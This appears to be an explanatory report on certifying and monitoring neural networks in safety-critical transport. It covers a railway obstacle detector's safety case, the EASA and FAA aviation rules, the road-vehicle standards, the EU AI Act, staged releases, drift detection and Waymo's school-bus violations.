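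The claim about the scanner is the weakest part of the argument. By the 3/n rule, the team would need 300 obstacles that the network missed and the scanner caught. If the network misses one obstacle in 10,000, collecting them would take three million encounters, or 41 years for a fleet of 100 trains. Testing the scanner on obstacles that earlier, worse networks missed is much quicker, but those obstacles were probably easier to detect. Until the team has better evidence, the operator could run the train more slowly, fence the line or keep a driver on board.

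Doubts about individual claims also add up. If the team is 95% sure of each of the six claims, it may be only 70% sure that all six are true.

People who write a safety case to confirm what they already believe can overlook an obvious danger. In 2006, a fire on a British Nimrod patrol aircraft killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A reviewer should therefore spend the most time on the third column of the table.

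### Aviation rules in preparation

EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, has detailed plans for regulating neural networks, but the new rules are not yet binding. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025 and contains general requirements for all of aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt these requirements to individual areas of aviation.

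EASA also publishes a concept paper to guide companies that want approval before the rules are ready. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment on 3 June. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and on systems that operate without a person present.

The matching industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the standard, gave a target of June 2026, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In late October, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

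Aviation engineers grade functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through level D, where the effect would be minor, to level E, where there would be no effect on safety. The first issue of ED-324 will cover only functions at level C or below, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the evidence that EASA's guidance calls for. Developers have to:

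- measure performance on independent data that reflect real operating conditions
- put a number on how much worse the network could do on new inputs
- test small disturbances and abnormal situations
- show that converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not made it worse.

The second item is difficult because the classical theoretical limits on the error of large networks are often so loose that they allow an error rate of 100%. EASA leaves the choice of tools and processes open, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out.

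The US regulator, the FAA, works from individual projects instead. Its test case was a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is level D because the pilot can ignore the suggestion. Collins submitted the network's design, operating limits and test results, along with a description of its training data, and the FAA agreed in writing on which evidence would show compliance. The FAA did not treat the network more leniently for being only one part of a larger program.

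### Road vehicles and the AI Act

Carmakers combine several standards because each covers a different kind of failure. ISO 26262 covers defects. At its strictest level, it requires dangerous random hardware failures to occur less than once in 100 million hours, but it sets no such rate for software. Uber's car in Tempe hit a pedestrian without any reported sensor or system failure, so a standard about defects alone is not enough. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers systems that work as designed but cannot handle a situation. Under it, developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and set their own acceptable level of risk. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts both approaches to AI, including its training data.

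UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case and sets no minimum score for driving. Developers must choose indicators that would show if a claim in their safety case proves false in service, such as the number of obstacles that a train's neural network and scanner both detect late.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, does contain numbers, though they apply to the whole car. In its original version, the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if

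time to collision > speed difference / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

For a vehicle 10 metres per second slower, this gives 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.2 seconds. Such a rule works for a few defined manoeuvres. In January 2026, a UN expert group approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general, which relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer and in-service reports.

Two documents apply across industries. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI components into those that existing safety standards can cover, those that need additional measures and those for which no adequate measures are known. The report is advisory, and a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. The second document, the European Union's AI Act, is law, and its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Developers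 must declare the system's accuracy and protect it against errors and attacks, including adversarial examples.

An amendment postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under Section A of the Act's first annex.

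Neither date makes Article 15 apply directly to the train. The Act lists trains, cars and aircraft in Section B, where its requirements take effect only through each industry's own rules. EASA is doing this for aviation through NPA 2025-07. The amendment also stopped the Act's requirements from applying directly to machinery. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the Commission now has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards, and that technical standards cannot replace legal protection in the meantime.

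None of these documents sets a maximum miss rate for a network that detects obstacles:

| Document | Robustness evidence | Fixed numbers | Change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 (proposed) | performance and robustness tests in the declared domain | none; developers define indicators | offline retraining, then a documented change process |
| EASA's concept paper | independent test data, limits for new inputs, disturbance tests | none; applicants set targets | impact analysis, then repeat the affected checks |
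| ISO 26262 | controlled development, hardware failure analysis | hardware only | impact analysis |
| ISO 21448 | search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour | none; developers set targets | new evaluation of the risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | checks of data, training and the finished network | none; developers set targets | new evaluation of the safety argument |
| UL 4600 | safety case with indicators | none | revised safety case |
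| UN Regulation 157 | track tests, road tests and audits | yes, for some manoeuvres | approval authority reviews relevant changes |
| AI Act, Article 15 | declared accuracy, protection against errors and attacks | none | new assessment after a substantial change |

Letting the developer set the target miss rate is reasonable, because the tolerable rate depends on speed, traffic and backup systems. But because targets can differ, a buyer learns very little from the claim "compliant with ISO 21448" without seeing the target.

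Approval applies to a particular version. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that under EASA's guidance even a new computer for the same network requires an impact analysis. This is sensible, since converting a network to run on another chip can change individual decisions. For medical devices, the US regulator (the FDA) can approve a plan for certain changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass. The manufacturer can then retrain within that plan without a new application. A railway could use the same approach to add winter images to the training data, but probably not to add a new camera.

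### Can a good process replace measured performance?

The FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on how developers build a network and too little on the finished network. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six properties of the model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to changed inputs. Applicants then have to show that the deployed system meets these requirements.

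The standard's committee at SAE International and EUROCAE instead calls its approach "performance-based", because safety in machine learning depends on reaching set thresholds. The process is meant to limit development errors, and developers must meet more objectives when a failure would be more serious.

The best argument for process evidence is that testing cannot show that a failure rate is very low. Regulators already approve conventional flight software mainly based on how it was developed, without measuring its failure rate. Process evidence is also needed to trust test results. A perfect test score is meaningless if frames from the test set leaked into training, and only records of how the team handled its data can rule this out.

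Process evidence is weaker for neural networks than for conventional software. Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, and two runs of the same training process produce networks that fail on different images. Also, nobody has shown that a given level of care in development leads to a given miss rate.

The FAA's argument is stronger wherever measurement is possible, and process records are the reason to trust the measurement. Level C is close to the limit of what can be measured. On large aircraft, a failure of that severity should occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours, and checking this takes 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft could fly those hours in about a year. At level A, the maximum rate is one failure in a billion hours, which is too low for any test to check. A good process can't make up for that missing evidence on its own, so keeping neural networks out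 of levels A and B is right for now.

### Releasing a new version in stages

Suppose the railway has retrained its network, but a conversion fault makes the new version fail to detect one obstacle in 100. If the operator installs the new version on all 100 trains at once, the trains will meet 1,400 obstacles in the first week, and the network will fail to detect about 14 of them. If the operator installs it on only two trains, they will meet 28 obstacles that week, and the network will probably detect them all.

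Starting with two trains limits the harm but also makes the fault hard to find. The chance of even one miss in that week is only 24%. A month without a miss, or 120 encounters, would only rule out miss rates above 2.5%. A small first stage can reveal crashes, overheating and needless braking, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the network meets a target of one miss in 10,000.

Shadow running avoids this problem. The new network processes the live camera frames on every train, but only the old network can apply the brakes. The operator records both outputs and has people check the frames where they differ. In five months, 100 trains would collect the necessary 30,000 encounters without adding risk to people on the track. The concept paper's Proposed Issue 03 also allows for such "shadow operations", according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of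 the paper's opening chapters.

Shadow running has two gaps. If both networks miss the same person, their outputs agree and nobody checks the frame. The new network also never controls the train, so the operator can't see what happens after its braking decisions. The small first stage is still useful for observing this, once shadow running has gone well.

Before the release, the operator should write a rule for each stage that says when to roll back, or return to the old version. If trains normally brake needlessly ten times a week, random variation would produce 20 or more such stops in only about one week in 290, so 20 is a reasonable trigger. A single missed person should also trigger rollback. The old version has to work with the current maps and camera software, which engineers can confirm only by trying it. If the old network has the same fault, rollback won't help, and the operator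 has to restrict where or when the trains run.

### Detecting drift

A network with fixed weights can perform worse over time because the world around it changes. Engineers call this drift. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that organisations will have to define measurable indicators and detect deviations from them in service. Monitors that check single frames can miss a slow change, so drift tests compare data from whole weeks or months.

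One common measure for inputs is the population stability index:

index = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 50% of the frames in the test data were bright, 30% medium and 20% dark. In November, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is (−0.2) × ln 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 × ln 2, or 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are harmless and values above 0.25 need action. This value falls between the two, so the team should check whether the network was tested on enough dark frames.

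Ordinary significance tests work poorly here because a fleet records so many frames that even trivial changes become statistically significant. In a million independent frames, a rise in the share of wet scenes from 10% to 10.2% is more than six standard deviations. Frames from the same journey are also far from independent, so the team should compare journeys rather than individual frames.

Output tests monitor what the network reports. If the fleet normally detects about 100 people a week near the track, random variation is about ten either way, so a week with 60 is a clear warning. The cause may be a dirty lens or a school holiday. Neither kind of test shows whether the network is making more mistakes. Some changes don't appear in the images. For example, if the operator decides that trains must now brake for deer, the correct output for images of deer changes, even though the images look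 the same.

To measure the miss rate itself, the operator needs correct answers, which arrive late. Labelling random frames is impractical. With two ten-second encounters a day, one frame in 4,320 shows an obstacle, and at the target miss rate only one in 43 million shows an obstacle that the network missed. At a minute per frame, a person would have to label nonstop for 82 years to find one miss on average.

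The train's own recordings can supply many of the labels. Suppose the network first detects a person at 450 metres. Software can check the recording to see whether the person was already visible between 760 and 480 metres, where the network should have raised the alarm. If so, the operator has found a miss, even if nobody was in danger. This method cannot find obstacles that no sensor ever detected, so the operator also needs reports from track workers, drivers of other trains and the public.

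### Robotaxis and school buses

Outsiders found one of the best-known faults of this kind. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations, and by 20 November the school district had counted 19, including one in which a pupil was still in the road. In a separate case in Atlanta, a Waymo robotaxi stopped and then drove around the bus, so failure to recognise the bus was probably not the whole problem.

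US federal law does not require a regulator to approve a driving system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must recall them if they find a safety defect. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It had already sent them new software by 17 November, so the recall was mainly a formal record of the defect and the repair.

The repair did not stop the violations. The district reported that at least five occurred after Waymo said it had updated the software, and more followed the recall. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

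A short period without violations would not have proved that the update worked. The district had recorded about 1.4 violations a week since the start of term, and at that rate two weeks without one would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level would have taken about 21 weeks without a violation, more than half a school year.

The district had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving, and the company declined. That restriction would have narrowed the operational domain for a few hours a day and reduced the danger to children whether or not the new software worked.
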